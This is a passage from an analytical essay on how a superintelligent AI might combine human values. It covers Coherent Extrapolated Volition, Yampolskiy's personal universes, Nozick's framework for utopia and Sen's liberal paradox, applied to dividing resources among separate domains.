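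Two further clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. Before the AI counts a person's desire, it checks whether that person wants it counted. Bostrom's example is an alcoholic who wants a drink but wishes they didn't. The AI may also rewrite the whole procedure if people's extrapolated selves would prefer another one.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolated wishes are better guides than others. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of this, which he calls ad hoc.

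*Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would want, as when the AI can establish only that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Growing up can increase spread, because a person who has not decided what sort of person to be has also not settled the thousands of choices that follow from that decision. It can also reduce spread, since someone undecided between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

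*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, a person may reject a banana when they have one but complain when they don't. Fred's wish is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI can still help this person, for instance by letting them pick their own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

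*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, and his wish to spare Steve is at medium distance.

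Yudkowsky thinks that people who help each other should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard a helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run other people's lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to a superintelligence. If Fred dismisses a genie's warning and the genie then grants a wish that kills him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and the genie shooting him.

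A superintelligence might predict Fred far better than any friend could. But beyond short distance, Fred cannot check the prediction by asking himself whether it is right. If he objects to a medium-distance claim about his volition, his objection may only confirm that he has not yet had the education the claim assumes.

When spread and muddle become too great, Yudkowsky's AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way instead of guessing. It does not have to predict each individual precisely, because populations can be more predictable than their members. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposal. Likewise, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

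If the AI models a suffering person in enough detail, the model might itself suffer. Yudkowsky requires the AI's models not to be conscious, but worries that this limit could bias the results, especially on questions such as which simulations are conscious. Bostrom suggests that the AI could start with rough guesses. It is already more plausible that humanity would want people to have rich and happy lives than to sit on stools in a dark room in pain. If these guesses suggest that people would condemn cruel simulations, the AI can avoid running them while it improves its estimates.

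### Coherence without a majority vote

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and few people strongly disagree. It increases as more people agree and as they agree more strongly, which Yudkowsky describes as having stronger emotions or more settled philosophy. Opposition reduces coherence, but muddled opposition reduces it less.

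In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but invented weights show how this could work. Suppose each person in the large group counts for 0.1 and each person in the small group counts for 0.9. The large group's total is 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the small group's is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the AI would not carry out the majority's wish. It would not necessarily carry out the minority's wish either, because a narrow lead may be enough to block a plan but not to impose one.

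In a remark on LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, and should otherwise keep acceptable options open. The word "coherent" therefore doesn't imply that people's wishes must all agree. Bostrom answers the worry about blending incompatible ways of life with an analogy to cooking. A mixture of everyone's favourite dishes would taste terrible, but people with different favourites can still agree that food should not be toxic. The AI could prevent food poisoning and let people choose their own dishes. The main uncertainty about CEV is how far agreement would extend beyond such basic matters.

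Counting the strength of people's wishes brings back the problem of comparing Ann's units with Bob's, which giving them both more knowledge does not solve. If settled conviction gets extra weight, a fanatic will outweigh a doubter unless the extrapolation first weakens the fanatic's conviction. But counting strength can also protect minorities and the beings they care about. Arbital argues that a small group of people who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence.

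One way to let people spend influence where they care most is Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain over decisions. Bargaining needs a baseline, meaning what happens if the delegates do not agree, and in the original model one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. Count heaven as 1 and no future at all as 0, and suppose any other dictator would create heaven for everyone. Failed talks are then worth

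0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person, which is worse than nothing. The spiteful 1% could demand all the resources in the universe in exchange for not tormenting anybody. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out a random dictator as the baseline. It is also a general warning about weighing wishes by strength, since a wish to harm others can be very strong.

### Why prevention needs less agreement

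Yudkowsky uses the term *influence* for what the AI does based on coherent wishes. He would require less agreement for the AI to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. If there were a thousand possible futures, for example, wrongly ruling out one would still leave people 999 to choose from, whereas wrongly selecting one would eliminate the other 999.

Yudkowsky also wants distance and spread to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Protecting them unnecessarily would do less harm than allowing the destruction of something people will badly miss.

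The rule is less clear when the same outcome can be described in two ways. "Stop people from dying of old age" sounds like prevention and "keep everyone biologically young" sounds like a specific future, but the same treatment would do both. Yudkowsky's answer would depend on how narrow the resulting set of futures is, and he does not say how to measure that. The rule also tends to preserve existing arrangements, although it gives strong weight to objections to present practices from people's distant future selves.

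### The starting procedure and the world it leads to

Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic* because it is meant to run first and then, if humanity would want this, replace itself with something else, such as a constitution, a legislature or a different AI. Bostrom suggests that the AI might set up a paternalistic successor to supervise everyone, or help to establish a democratic world government. It might also give each person a share of resources and then work in the background like a law of nature, preventing theft and assault. If humanity would want no such AI, it should shut itself down safely.

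Yudkowsky treats the world that people might go on to inhabit as a separate matter, and calls it a "Nice Place to Live". He would like it to have a small set of universal background rules that work like laws of nature and that everybody could learn in a reasonable time. He would happily drop the present rule that people age, weaken and die. But he doesn't want programmers to build these ideas into the initial dynamic, because they are guesses, they add complexity, and some would be hard to remove later. A good initial dynamic could determine whether people want them.

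Yudkowsky did not separate the two purposes in the first version of his essay, which he declared obsolete two days later. He argued that if the rules on coherence and influence are fixed at the start, people may need unrealistic unanimity to replace the programmers' procedure with a much better one. Any replacement would tend to be a political compromise, and people can hardly remove a rule that requires compromise if they must first compromise on how to remove it. He therefore demoted these rules to possible features of a Nice Place to Live, and would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they did not obstruct better ones. The example of a strong 10% holding off a muddled 60% thus illustrates how a later system might handle disagreement.

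An older LessWrong wiki entry goes further and says Yudkowsky considered CEV itself obsolete almost immediately. He did write in 2005 that he might scrap it, but in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he still referred readers to the 2004 essay for the case against giving an AI whatever values its programmers happen to like. The Arbital page also defends the proposal at length.

The demotion leaves open how the initial dynamic should combine billions of wishes into one decision about its own replacement. Yudkowsky suggests that a "sufficiently strong win" might be enough to rewrite the procedure, but he gives no threshold. A low threshold would let a slim majority remove protections that others rely on, while a high one would restore the inertia he wanted to avoid.

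### Moral growth and the programmers' share

Yudkowsky's argument from moral growth has three premises. The first is that people's moral beliefs have improved. In living memory, American law made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus, and Bostrom adds that burning cats was popular entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. The second is that present beliefs probably contain errors just as serious, such as, Yudkowsky suggests, keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The third is that a powerful AI with fixed values would preserve these errors, perhaps for ever. The conclusion is that the AI should be able to act on what people would come to believe, which a fixed code of present values does not allow.

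The argument needs a way to tell growth from mere change, since almost any society will approve of the changes that produced its current views. Arbital points out that ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Asking it what people would think in a thousand years would not have avoided the mistake, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and people might by then have damaged their minds while trying to modify them. CEV treats a change as growth if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This gives the AI something definite to compute, but it relies on a view about where moral knowledge comes from. Someone who believes it comes from revelation or tradition has reason to reject the standard before seeing any results.

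A fixed list also fails by leaving things out. Yudkowsky imagines that human psychology contains 245 drives and that programmers transfer only ten of them to an AI. The AI would then sacrifice the other 235 whenever they got in the way, as in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, where robots protect people from harm but disregard their liberty. CEV starts from whole minds so that nobody has to complete the list.

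Yudkowsky also argues that the people who build the AI are ordinary people whose technical skill gives them no right to a larger vote than anyone else. In his view, if they program in their own values, they take over the world. When a correspondent suggested giving more weight to the wise, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who define wisdom for this purpose would be taking over the world by proxy.

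Yudkowsky admits that the programmers cannot avoid all influence, because "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They choose how to define "knew more" in code and whose minds the AI reads. He would let them abandon a failed design and try another, but not browse through many designs for one they like. Three attempts, his suggested maximum, amount to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. That figure covers only the choice among finished designs, and the programmers have much more influence when they decide which three to write. Equal votes inside the procedure therefore do not give everyone an equal part in choosing the procedure.

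### Advice for an enemy

People object to CEV by raising the case of Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky responds by asking whether they want him to listen to Dennis, and what general policy they would recommend instead. He says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it.

He then imagines that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence. They have solved the technical problems and still hold all of al-Qaeda's moral views, but they are cautious and fear that an error of their own could ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI and sincerely wanted to do it well. "Follow the Qur'an" is useless, because he would never take that advice. They need advice that could save a person from errors he cannot see, and they could persuade the American to accept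 it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

They would tell him to consult a wiser version of himself. They might fear that his errors go too deep even for that, so they would also tell him to include the whole world, since he would not agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky asks what he would advise al-Qaeda to do in the same position, and follows that advice himself. The argument has four premises:

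1. A builder may be deeply wrong about values without knowing it.
2. Advice that would save a mistaken enemy from his errors could also save the builder from his own.
3. The advice must be acceptable from either side, so it cannot favour either by name.
4. Extrapolating everyone's wishes meets this condition, and "follow our values" does not.

The conclusion is that the builder should extrapolate everyone's wishes.

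Much of this shows only that each side would want to be included if the other side won. Wanting a say in an American AI does not by itself give al-Qaeda a reason to give Americans a say in its own. That step depends on the third premise, a principle of fairness that you should do as you would want your enemy to do in your position. A person who accepts this principle has already accepted most of the conclusion. Dennis rejects it, and Yudkowsky does not try to refute him. He asks what the remaining projects would have to fight over once people like Dennis are set aside.

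The first premise offers a reason to include other people that doesn't depend on fairness, since their wishes might protect a builder from his own mistakes. But extrapolation is already supposed to correct those mistakes. Including enemies helps only if his errors would survive the learning and reflection and theirs would not, and the reverse may be just as likely. Whether including them protects him therefore depends on what they would want after extrapolation. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) takes the optimistic view, while *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* takes the pessimistic one. A commenter on the latter guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. If the optimistic view is right, including enemies carries little risk, but there is also less reason to include them, because an AI that extrapolated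 only its builders would then treat everyone else well too.

The fourth premise is compatible with alternatives to CEV, since two enemies could also advise each other not to build the AI, or to give every person an equal domain. Reciprocity also doesn't cover everyone. Builders have nothing to fear or gain from an infant or a member of an uncontacted tribe, who will not build a superintelligence or give anyone advice. Arbital argues for including them because ignoring powerless living people seems especially unkind and because their relatives might object. The enemy argument is a good case against builders giving their own side special weight, but it doesn't establish that the AI must extrapolate everyone's volition.

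### Removing the motive to fight

If whoever builds the first superintelligence decides what it values, rivals have a reason to race or fight. Who wins matters much less if every project would use the same procedure and include the same people. Bostrom illustrates this with a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither wants a compromise in which girls go to school only until ninth grade, but both might accept CEV. The Taliban member believes that his religion is true and that there are good grounds for believing it, so he expects that humanity would accept it if people studied more and were less prejudiced. The humanist expects the same for her principles.

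Arbital uses the analogy of two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would dislike a figure in between. They could still agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

Like Alice and her partner with their bet on the cake, the Taliban member and the humanist find the deal attractive because each expects to win, though at least one of them is wrong. The agreement is safest before anyone knows the answer, because the loser would want to withdraw if the AI announced its result in advance. A believer who thinks faith must do without evidence might refuse from the start.

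Whether CEV removes the motive to fight also depends on each side's chance of winning. Suppose a group values a future under its own rules at 100, a future under CEV at 80, and a future under its rivals at 0. With an even chance of winning, it can expect 50 from a race and should prefer CEV. With a 90% chance, it can expect 90 and should race. If racing also brings a 20% risk that a badly built AI kills everyone, the expected value of racing falls from 90 to 72, and CEV is again the better choice. A strong group therefore has most reason to accept CEV when it takes the danger of rushing to build AI seriously.

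A commenter on the Arbital page also notes that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of many people who now have more than an equal share, including nearly all the researchers, investors and regulators involved. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter argues, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. That might mean giving more weight to those who could do the most damage, which is hard to defend as fair. Yudkowsky wants equal votes both to be fair and to prevent fights, but these two aims can favour different weights.

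Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for the first advanced AI. It recommends that the first system do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that people agree beforehand to attempt CEV afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still support CEV in *Aligned to whom?*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve. They would include all living humans in the extrapolation because that is the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle, though they do not claim it is ideal.

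Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the question of whose values to choose as a distraction for now. They argue that nobody can yet reliably give an AI any chosen goal, so a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, including its makers, whatever values they had picked. In their view, debating how to use one also encourages governments to think of it as a prize. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, and they point out that countries can agree to a ban without first agreeing on whose values a superintelligence should have.

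## Giving each person a domain of their own

Ann, Bob and Cem were hard to serve because all three had to live with the same option. If Ann can have X while Bob and Cem have Y, she gets her 100 and they each get their 10. The raw sum, the rescaled sum and the product all rank this arrangement first, so nobody has to decide how Ann's units compare with Bob's. Nobody has to predict what the three would agree on after long reflection either. People who favour individual domains think that most disagreements would be like this if there were enough space and matter for everyone. For example, a monastery and a nightclub need a common rule about noise mainly because they are on the same street.

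Separate domains work as well as they do for Ann, Bob and Cem only if what happens in one domain does not affect people in the others, and people do not care too much about how others live.

### An equal share of the Solar System

In his 2001 sketch, Yudkowsky has the sysop offer every living person, rich or poor, the same choice. They can upload and take a six-billionth of the Solar System (about six billion people were then alive), stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it.

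The Solar System has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg, so each share comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, somewhat more than the large asteroid Vesta. Yudkowsky suggests that the people who stay behind could fairly keep the whole Earth if their fraction of humanity is at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, or 18,000 people. But nearly all of the mass is in the Sun, and this calculation treats a kilogram of solar hydrogen as equal to a kilogram of farmland. If the Sun is excluded, the Earth is about 1/450 of the remaining mass, and about 13 million people would have to stay. The size of an "equal share" therefore depends on what is being measured.

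Uploaded minds might copy themselves within seconds. If the sysop redivided the Solar System every time a new person appeared, people could reproduce themselves into poverty almost at once. Yudkowsky proposes two rules to prevent this. The sysop divides the available mass once, among the people then alive, and afterwards tracks who owns what. Nobody may create a new citizen without giving that citizen at least one "Minimum Living Space", which he suggests might be enough computing power for a superhuman mind to run at full speed and keep forming memories until the universe ends, or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri.

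Suppose Ann's share is worth 1,048,576 living spaces, which is 2²⁰. She copies herself and gives the copy half her property, then both of them do the same, and so on. After *k* doublings there are 2^*k* citizens, each with 2^(20 − *k*) living spaces. Ten doublings produce 1,024 citizens with 1,024 living spaces each. Twenty produce 1,048,576 citizens with one each, and none of them can create anybody else without giving up their own. Copying faster only means they reach the limit sooner. A share twice as large allows just one more doubling.

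Bob starts with the same share and makes no copies. Under Yudkowsky's rules, he keeps his 1,048,576 living spaces whatever Ann does. If the sysop instead redivided everything equally after Ann's twenty doublings, 1,048,577 people would share 2,097,152 living spaces, and Bob would be left with about two.

Tracked property protects Bob, but it puts the whole burden of Ann's growth on her copies. The last of them start life with a millionth of Bob's share, which he got because he was alive on the day of the division. A defender can reply that each copy still has enough for a full life, which no child born today is guaranteed. That reply depends on how large the minimum share is. If the sysop raises it 16-fold, newcomers are better off, but Ann's population can double only 16 times. No domain can set the minimum for itself, because the rule exists to limit what domains do. Yudkowsky offered the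 scheme only to show that the problem has a solution, and he thought computing power might be so plentiful that nobody would need a limit.

### Personal universes

Everyone in the 2001 scheme still lives under the same laws of physics. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated world instead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, splits the problem of aligning an AI with human values into three parts: learning each person's values, combining them into a set everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes the first part will be solved and wants to make the second unnecessary.

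He expects simulations to eventually become so detailed that people inside cannot tell them from physical reality. He proposes a "Universal Turing Test", in which a person examines a world and everyone in it to judge whether it is synthetic. Once simulations reliably pass, the AI gives each person an "individual simulated universe" and keeps adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection. The user can be a king, a slave or a villain, can ask for challenges that grow with their skill, and can undo actions they regret. Since each universe follows one person's values, the AI does not have to combine the values of different people.

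People could also visit each other's universes, or share one by accepting a common set of values. A shared universe would suit each occupant less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

The proposal removes the need to combine values inside a private universe. Outside, a superintelligence still has to run the computers, divide resources among the universes, and stop users from sabotaging each other's worlds or the physical one. These tasks are a large part of a sysop's job, but Yampolskiy lists them as unsolved problems and leaves security to future work. He also lists as an advantage that a failure of the AI would endanger only the simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants. That may be true of an AI that designs one person's world, but a failure in the AI that runs all the computers would endanger everyone.

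Learning even one person's values is hard. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong. The wish is about 200 words long, limits serious illness to fifteen days a year and even defines "year". But it does not mention other people, so an AI could grant it in full and leave the wisher alone for ever. Yampolskiy agrees that such wording is far from foolproof.

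He claims that personal universes are strictly better for everyone except people who want others to have less suitable worlds. This exception is too narrow. A doctor may want to cure real patients, and a mother may want her grown son to share her faith. Neither wants others to have less suitable worlds, but a private universe cannot give either of them what they want.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

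The idea of separate worlds for different people is older than either scheme. In part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick lists many people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and looks for an arrangement that lets people try different kinds.

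He begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and then live in it with the people you imagined. Every rational person there can do the same, so they may stay with you or leave for a world of their own. If they leave, your world continues without them, and you may leave it too. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that the model assumes people lose nothing by creating or leaving a world. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and that they believe would last.

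Free exit limits what anyone can take from the others. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of goods together, and nine of them could produce 95 without the tenth. If the tenth person demands more than five units, the other nine have fewer than 95 left and would do better in a world without him. A stable world therefore can't have a tyrant, because his subjects would imagine the same world without him and move there.

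Under the same reasoning, a person whose presence doesn't benefit the others gets nothing. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, makes a related complaint about the minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. Nozick thought this state was the real-world counterpart of his model, but Wolff argues that for many people who are old, sick or poor, it is more of a nightmare than a dream. Yudkowsky's equal division of the Solar System answers much of this complaint, because everybody then starts with property of their own. Nozick, however, held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly or receive through voluntary exchange, however unequal the result.

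Nozick's state would allow communities to impose much stricter rules than its own. A commune could ban private property and a religious order could regulate its members' daily lives, as long as people joined freely. He rejected only utopian projects that force everyone into one pattern.

Earlier in the same book, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. A private universe with no other real people in it is close to this machine. *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a 2024 post by Roko on the forum LessWrong, would use people's extrapolated wishes to build them separate utopias. One participant in the discussion claims that nobody's extrapolated wish would be for a utopia in the physical world, where the laws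 of physics would constrain it. Someone who wants to climb the real Everest seems to be a counterexample, unless reflection would change their mind.

Defenders can argue that people refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their present lives were simulated and they could leave, and roughly half wanted to stay. Domains can also accommodate both groups, since anyone who wants the physical world could take a share of it.

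### The prude, the lewd reader and one book

People in separate domains can still care about what happens in each other's, which creates the conflict that Amartya Sen identified in 1970. Like Arrow, Sen wanted a rule that works for any set of preferences, never produces a cycle and follows any preference that everyone shares. He also wanted it to let at least two people each decide one personal matter, meaning a choice between two outcomes that differ only in that person's own life. He proved that no rule can do all of this.

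His example has a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the lewd man. The lewd man would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

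Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, so "nobody" must rank above "the prude". Whether the lewd reader reads it or nobody does is the lewd reader's business, so "the lewd reader" must rank above "nobody". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader, so "the prude" must rank above "the lewd reader". The result is a cycle:

the prude > the lewd reader > nobody > the prude

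Whichever outcome the sysop chooses, one of its own requirements ranks another outcome higher.

Giving each man a copy in his own domain does not help. There are then four possible outcomes. In the table below, each man's outcomes are scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the prude's score first.

| | The lewd reader reads | The lewd reader abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
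| The prude abstains | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The prude does better by abstaining and the lewd reader by reading, whatever the other man does. If each decides for himself, they get 2 each, although both would prefer the outcome that gives them 3 each. Keeping each man's domain secret from the other would spare the prude some distress, but his preference is about what the other man reads, which secrecy does not change.

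Nozick replied to Sen that rights should not enter a group ranking. People exercise their rights, which settles some features of the world, and the group chooses only among the options that remain. The prude abstains, the lewd reader reads, and there is no cycle. This gives up the principle that the group should follow unanimous preferences, but in this case the two men agree only because each cares more about the other's reading than about his own.

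The men could also agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd reader will not. Each would then be tempted to cheat, so the sysop would have to watch them and force the prude, in his own home, to finish a book he hates. It could enforce the deal more reliably than any court, but people who wanted a domain to escape such supervision might prefer a sysop that refuses to enforce such contracts.

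Sen's result does not show that domains are a bad idea. The two men lose little by reading what they like. Someone who believes that her brother's way of life will send him to hell loses much more, and domains cannot remove that loss. A defender of domains has to say that her brother's life is still his to run, which is a moral claim that not everybody accepts.

### Rules for every domain

Few people would let a domain torture its members, but agreeing on the other universal rules is harder. In *Invariances* (2001), Nozick divided ethics into several layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that he thought a society may enforce only the first layer, the "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights. These rights require others to leave a person alone, for example by not hitting her or taking her property.

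Negative rights forbid anyone to lock up a woman who wants to leave her community, but they do not oblige anyone to give her somewhere to go. The Minimum Living Space guarantees her a place, so it goes beyond Nozick's list. If she may sell that space, she can end up with nothing, like the poor people in Wolff's objection, but if the sysop forbids the sale, it is overruling an adult about her own property.

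A similar problem arises with the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick wrote that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. If he is right, a domain could require newcomers to promise never to leave, and the sysop would hold them to it. A defender of domains who objects to this could bar people from giving away one living space or the right to leave, and let them bargain over everything else. Even these two limits would override a monk who wants his vow to bind him.

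The sysop can't enforce even a short list without knowing what happens inside every domain. Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth too, able to stop someone from building an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. Defenders can reply that an AI could inspect everything and report only violations, so that no human learns what anyone else does in private. This would keep people from prying into each other's lives, but it wouldn't satisfy those who object to surveillance by anyone at all.

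Somebody must also decide what goes on the list. In 2005 Russell Wallace, who was arguing on the mailing list SL4 for a scheme called "domain protection", suggested adding an "escape clause" to CEV that would let people who disliked the path others were taking choose their own. Michael Wilson replied in *Re: Extrapolated volition* (2005) that if an escape clause is a good idea, humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce one anyway. But he also suspected that CEV's outcome would depend on its initial design more than Yudkowsky would like. If so, people who want a way out have good reason to ask for it in the initial design. Wilson still preferred to adjust the process rather than write rules directly, because he feared that programmers' badly thought-out rules would bind all later history.

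### Leaving the domain one was born in

People born into a domain live under rules that its founders chose. Nozick noted that real communities, unlike the worlds in his model, might hide the alternatives from their members. He thought children must somehow learn what other communities exist, even though their parents may consider it important that they never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He also asked what people may take with them when they leave, and whether they owe their community anything for their education.

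The Supreme Court of Canada faced part of this problem in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). The Hutterites, a Christian group, hold all their property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, and the men sued for a share of the colony's assets. The court held that they were entitled to nothing, although they had worked there for years.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that people can be free to leave a group even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, had argued in 2002 that those who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys and marry young, so they have neither the money nor the skills to live elsewhere.

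A sysop could do more about this than a court can. Under the 2001 scheme, each new citizen owns at least one living space, so someone who leaves has a place to live and the means to run it. The sysop could also teach her the language of another domain and talk to her in private about life there, but it could not make her parents come with her. And if she grew up believing everyone outside is damned, she may refuse an offer she would have accepted with a different upbringing, much as Elster's fox gives up on the grapes.

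Communities may object that telling children about the outside world would destroy their way of life. Some are probably right, so a rule that children must be told is not neutral between ways of life. A defender of the rule can answer that if a community lasts only because its children don't know they can leave, then for those children it is much like what Nozick called an "east-berlin", a world that some inhabitants may not leave. The sysop could wait until the children are older to tell them, but then it must choose the age.

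Yampolskiy's universes raise an unusual version of this problem, since he suggests making users forget that they live in a simulation. He wants to spare them solipsism syndrome, the feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. But a user who has forgotten cannot ask to leave, because he doesn't know there is anywhere else. A user could arrange beforehand for the AI to wake him every ten years and ask if he wants to continue, but a child born in the simulation could not have arranged this.

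### Companions made to order

Few people would want a universe to themselves if it were empty. Yampolskiy says the other inhabitants could be "philosophical zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences, or non-player characters like those in video games. To pass his Universal Turing Test, they must remain convincing however long the user knows them. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can behave this way without feeling anything. If nothing can, a user who plays the villain is hurting real victims and breaking the rule against abuse that applies in every domain.

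One reply is that a superintelligence could play all the parts itself. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a man in agony without creating a man in agony, and an AI might do the same in a conversation. It is less clear that it could do this for a wife of fifty years, because she would need consistent memories, plans and moods, and the AI might have to run something very like a mind to produce them. A user could avoid that risk by accepting less convincing company or by living only with real people who agreed to join him.

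If companions are persons, they can still exist, but they need the same protection as everyone else. Whoever creates one has to give the companion a living space and let the companion leave. Creating a companion therefore takes a lot of resources, and the freedom to leave may defeat the purpose for a user who wanted someone who would never leave him.

He might then ask for a companion who is free to leave but whose strongest wish is to stay. A commenter on *The ELYSIUM Proposal* predicts that people would rather spend their time with companions "made bespoke" for them than with ordinary humans. Nozick's model rules out such companions by stipulating that nobody may imagine a world whose inhabitants are defined as wanting to live in it more than anywhere else. Without that restriction, a tyrant could have a stable world by imagining willing subjects. Nozick could assume the restriction, but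 a sysop that can create minds to order would have to enforce it as a law.

Such a law is hard to write. Parents already raise their children in the hope that the children will love them, and evolution gave infants a strong attachment to whoever looks after them. A defender of made-to-order companions can ask why designing a similar attachment is worse, especially if the companion is happy. One difference is that children usually grow out of total devotion and can come to resent their parents, while a designer can make a companion incapable of either. The law could therefore require that new minds be able to change their attachments, but someone would still have to decide how easy that change should be.

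### What people cannot divide

A sysop can divide matter and computing time, but people also want particular things that exist only once. In a 1981 essay, Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by auction. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction continues until nobody would rather have another person's goods than their own. An auction of the Solar System would not treat a kilogram of farmland as equal to a kilogram of hydrogen, since people could spend their budgets on whichever they valued more.

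Auctions work less well when groups want the same object. Suppose a religion with 10 million members and another with 100,000 both want Jerusalem in their domain. If each member of the larger religion gives up 1% of a share, together they can bid 100,000 shares. The smaller religion could match this only by giving up everything its members own. The auction therefore favours the larger group, much as a vote would.

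The sysop could build an exact copy of the city for each religion, but believers often value a place because of what happened there, and those events didn't happen in the copy. The two religions could instead take turns or govern the city jointly, as long as neither considers the other's presence a desecration. People can't be divided between domains either. If Ann wants to live with Bob and Bob wants to live alone, a defender of domains will say that Bob decides, and the defender can offer Ann only a simulated Bob.

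Some other questions need a single answer for everybody, such as who owns what the probes bring back from Alpha Centauri, how large the minimum living space should be, and how large each person's initial share should be. A participant in the discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* suggests that an aligned superintelligence could impose equal shares of computing power, so that nobody would have to bargain. Equal shares are an obvious choice for people with no prior claims, but people who own land or companies today will think they have such claims.

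Defenders can accept that these questions need a collective answer and use aggregated preferences or CEV for them alone. People would then have far fewer matters to settle together, and whoever lost a collective decision would still have a domain of their own. The sysop would have to know who takes part before settling any of these matters, including the size of the shares. Yudkowsky divided the Solar System by the number of living humans, so each human's share shrinks if other beings also have a claim to one.

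## Which beings count: sentience, animals, copies and future people

Suppose the sysop holds a vote on whether chimpanzees should get shares of the Solar System. If only humans vote, the result will depend on how much humans care about chimpanzees, and it may change if the AI also counts what chimpanzees want. Another vote can't settle who takes part in this one, because somebody would have to decide who takes part in that vote too. The political philosopher Robert Goodin made the general point in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group cannot choose its first members by a vote of its members, because nobody knows who they are until the vote is over.

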